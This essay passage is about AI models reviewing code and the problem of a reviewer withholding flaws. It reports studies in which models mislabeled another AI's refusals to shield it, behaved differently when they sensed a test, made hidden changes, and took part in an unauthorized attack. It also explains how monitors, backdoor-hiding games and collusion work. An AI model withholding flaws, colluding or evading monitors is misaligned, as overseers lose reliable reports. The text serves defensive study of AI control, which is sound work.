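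### Why q is hard to estimate

A benchmark score can't separate a reviewer's ability from its willingness to report problems, and that willingness can change with the consequences the reviewer expects. Lynch and colleagues had models judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused on ethical grounds in all 18 transcripts, so the correct label was "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, they told the models that developers would use the "non-compliant" label to train future models not to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of its answers to this version. When the "compliant" label carried the same kind of consequence instead, the model gave the wrong label in only 3.3% of its answers.

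Some models wrote in their reasoning that the AI had refused, then labeled it compliant anyway. The task wasn't code review, and the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to agree with. But if the two rates roughly approximate q, they fall on opposite sides of the 47% limit, and no single number would describe this model's willingness to report, even on the same transcripts.

Tests are also less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warned in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that this ability may have weakened the results of the alignment tests. It also noted minor misbehaviour that those tests had not caught. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both whether models sabotage research and whether they can distinguish a test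 from real use. A reviewer that reports everything in tests could have a measured q of zero but a much higher q in real use.

People can't easily settle the question by reading what the reviewer wrote. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing cooperated without authorization in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. The model made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing.

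The investigators saw no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they couldn't rule it out. It was one of the models that had taken part in the incident. Its analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, so they could check only samples. If such a report leaves something out, the cause could be an error, an overly charitable reading or deception, and the omission looks the same in each case.

### What a second, trusted reviewer adds

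A team doesn't have to choose between the two reviewers. If either one can stop a change, a flaw gets through only when both fail to report it. Assuming that their misses are independent,

joint miss rate = (q + (1 − q)s) × t

With s = 0.25, t = 0.60 and q = 0.10, the strong reviewer alone misses 32.5% of flaws, and the pair misses 19.5%. If the strong reviewer withholds every flaw it finds, the pair still catches the 40% that the monitor can find. The monitor therefore limits the share of flaws missed even if the team doesn't know q.

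Assuming that the reviewer and the monitor miss flaws independently is too optimistic, because a careful reviewer would withhold the flaws that the monitor is unlikely to find. If the monitor misses every withheld flaw and 60% of flaws overall, the pair misses 22.5%. The second reviewer still helps a good deal.

The team also pays for two reviews and gets more false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of sound changes by mistake, together they flag 19%. The monitor should reach its verdict independently, and the strong reviewer shouldn't be able to dismiss its findings. Using both reviewers makes sense for sensitive code and for every fix the strong reviewer proposes, since a strong untrusted model wrote those fixes.

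### What happens as the overseen model pulls ahead

The main weakness of trusted monitoring is that the strongest models may improve faster than the models a team can trust. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how much this matters by having language models play games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent. They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess:

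guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here G is the guard's rating in the game and H is the opponent's. Equally rated players each win half the time, and a guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The researchers also took each model's general rating from a public ranking based on people's votes. They then estimated how much a model's skill in each game increases with its general rating.

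The estimates below are for an opponent whose general rating is 400 points above the guard's:

| Game | What the opponent tries to do | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid identification by five other players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a monitor in a role-playing exercise | 9.4% |

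Success generally falls further as the gap grows. Debate looks much better than the rest only because a judge can be right half the time by guessing.

These percentages already allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Suppose a guard would have a 400-point advantage in the game over an equally capable opponent, but the real opponent is 400 points stronger. Suppose also that general strength translates fully into skill at the game for both. If the guard oversees the opponent directly, it wins 50% of the time. If a model halfway between them is added as an intermediate step, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. A team could try to get a trusted strong reviewer this way, but a failure at any step would spoil the result.

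The exact percentages deserve little weight. The general ratings of the models in the study span only 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from fitted lines. The models are old, and the researchers instructed them to deceive. In Backdoor Code, the guards saw only programs with a hidden flaw, so a guard that flagged everything would have done well.

In the code game, models improved much faster as opponents than as guards as they got stronger. They improved as opponents because they were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but a working flaw from a stronger model was no more likely to get past the guard. A weaker author would therefore have reduced the danger more than a stronger reviewer did. Prompt injection could cancel much of that benefit, since the attacker can supply a flaw that already works.

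Engels and colleagues studied a weak guard facing a strong opponent, whereas this design pairs a strong reviewer with a weak author. In their code game, the guards did not miss a larger share of working flaws when the author was stronger; this share corresponds to t. All the guards were trying to win, so the study provides no evidence about q.

### Safeguards

A reviewer from a different developer is less likely to share an aim with the model that wrote the code. In the labeling experiment, models from other developers gave the wrong label in 1% to 14% of answers, while most Claude models did so in more than 70%. But the refusals in this experiment matched Claude's values, so other refusals might have produced the opposite pattern. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes the related point that evaluators from a single model family may agree because they share assumptions.

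Another developer's model can still withhold flaws for its own reasons. *The End of Code Review* recommends requiring several independent models to agree before a merge. Two reviewers that each withhold a particular kind of flaw 10% of the time will both withhold it 1% of the time if they are independent, and about 3% of the time if their withholding has a correlation of 0.25. Either rate is a large improvement over a single reviewer, provided both reviewers can find the flaw.

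Idowu and colleagues describe measures against human collusion that a team could adapt. Agencies rotate staff so that inspectors don't get too close to the companies they inspect, and a team could assign reviewer models at random for the same reason. Sealed bids prevent bidders from seeing each other's bids, and reviewers could submit their findings without seeing anyone else's. These measures are easy to try, but they have been used mostly in human institutions, not in code review.

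Read-only access prevents the reviewer from changing the code, the tests or the record of its own review. In the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, most models made no hidden changes when they could, but one did so often. If the reviewer needs to run code, it can use a disposable copy. Read-only access doesn't prevent the reviewer from giving a false approval, though, or from suggesting a harmful change that a weak author may then make.

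The team can measure q by planting flaws that it is sure the reviewer can find, such as ones the same model has already reported in other projects. If the reviewer reports all of 300 such flaws, its chance of withholding that kind of flaw is probably below 1%. The estimate holds only if the reviewer can't tell planted flaws from real ones, and it doesn't extend to more serious flaws that the team never planted.

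Clear reporting rules are easy to add. When Lynch and colleagues defined "non-compliant" more strictly, Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label. A code reviewer should also be able to decline, and when it does, the harness should send the change to a person instead of treating it as approved. Some models still gave wrong labels when explicitly allowed to decline, so this only reduces the problem.

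Human sampling works best against a reviewer that withholds flaws often. Suppose that people read a random 10% of the approved changes and catch 60% of the flaws in them. They then have a 6% chance of finding any given withheld flaw. If the reviewer withholds 50 flaws, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, but if it withholds a single important flaw, they will probably miss it. People should therefore read all changes to the most sensitive code and sample the rest.

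A reviewer's good record may also stop applying when the model changes. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can modify or replace a model at almost no cost, which makes it unclear whether its past behaviour is still relevant. When a provider updates the reviewer, the team has to repeat its planted-flaw tests before relying on the old estimate of q.
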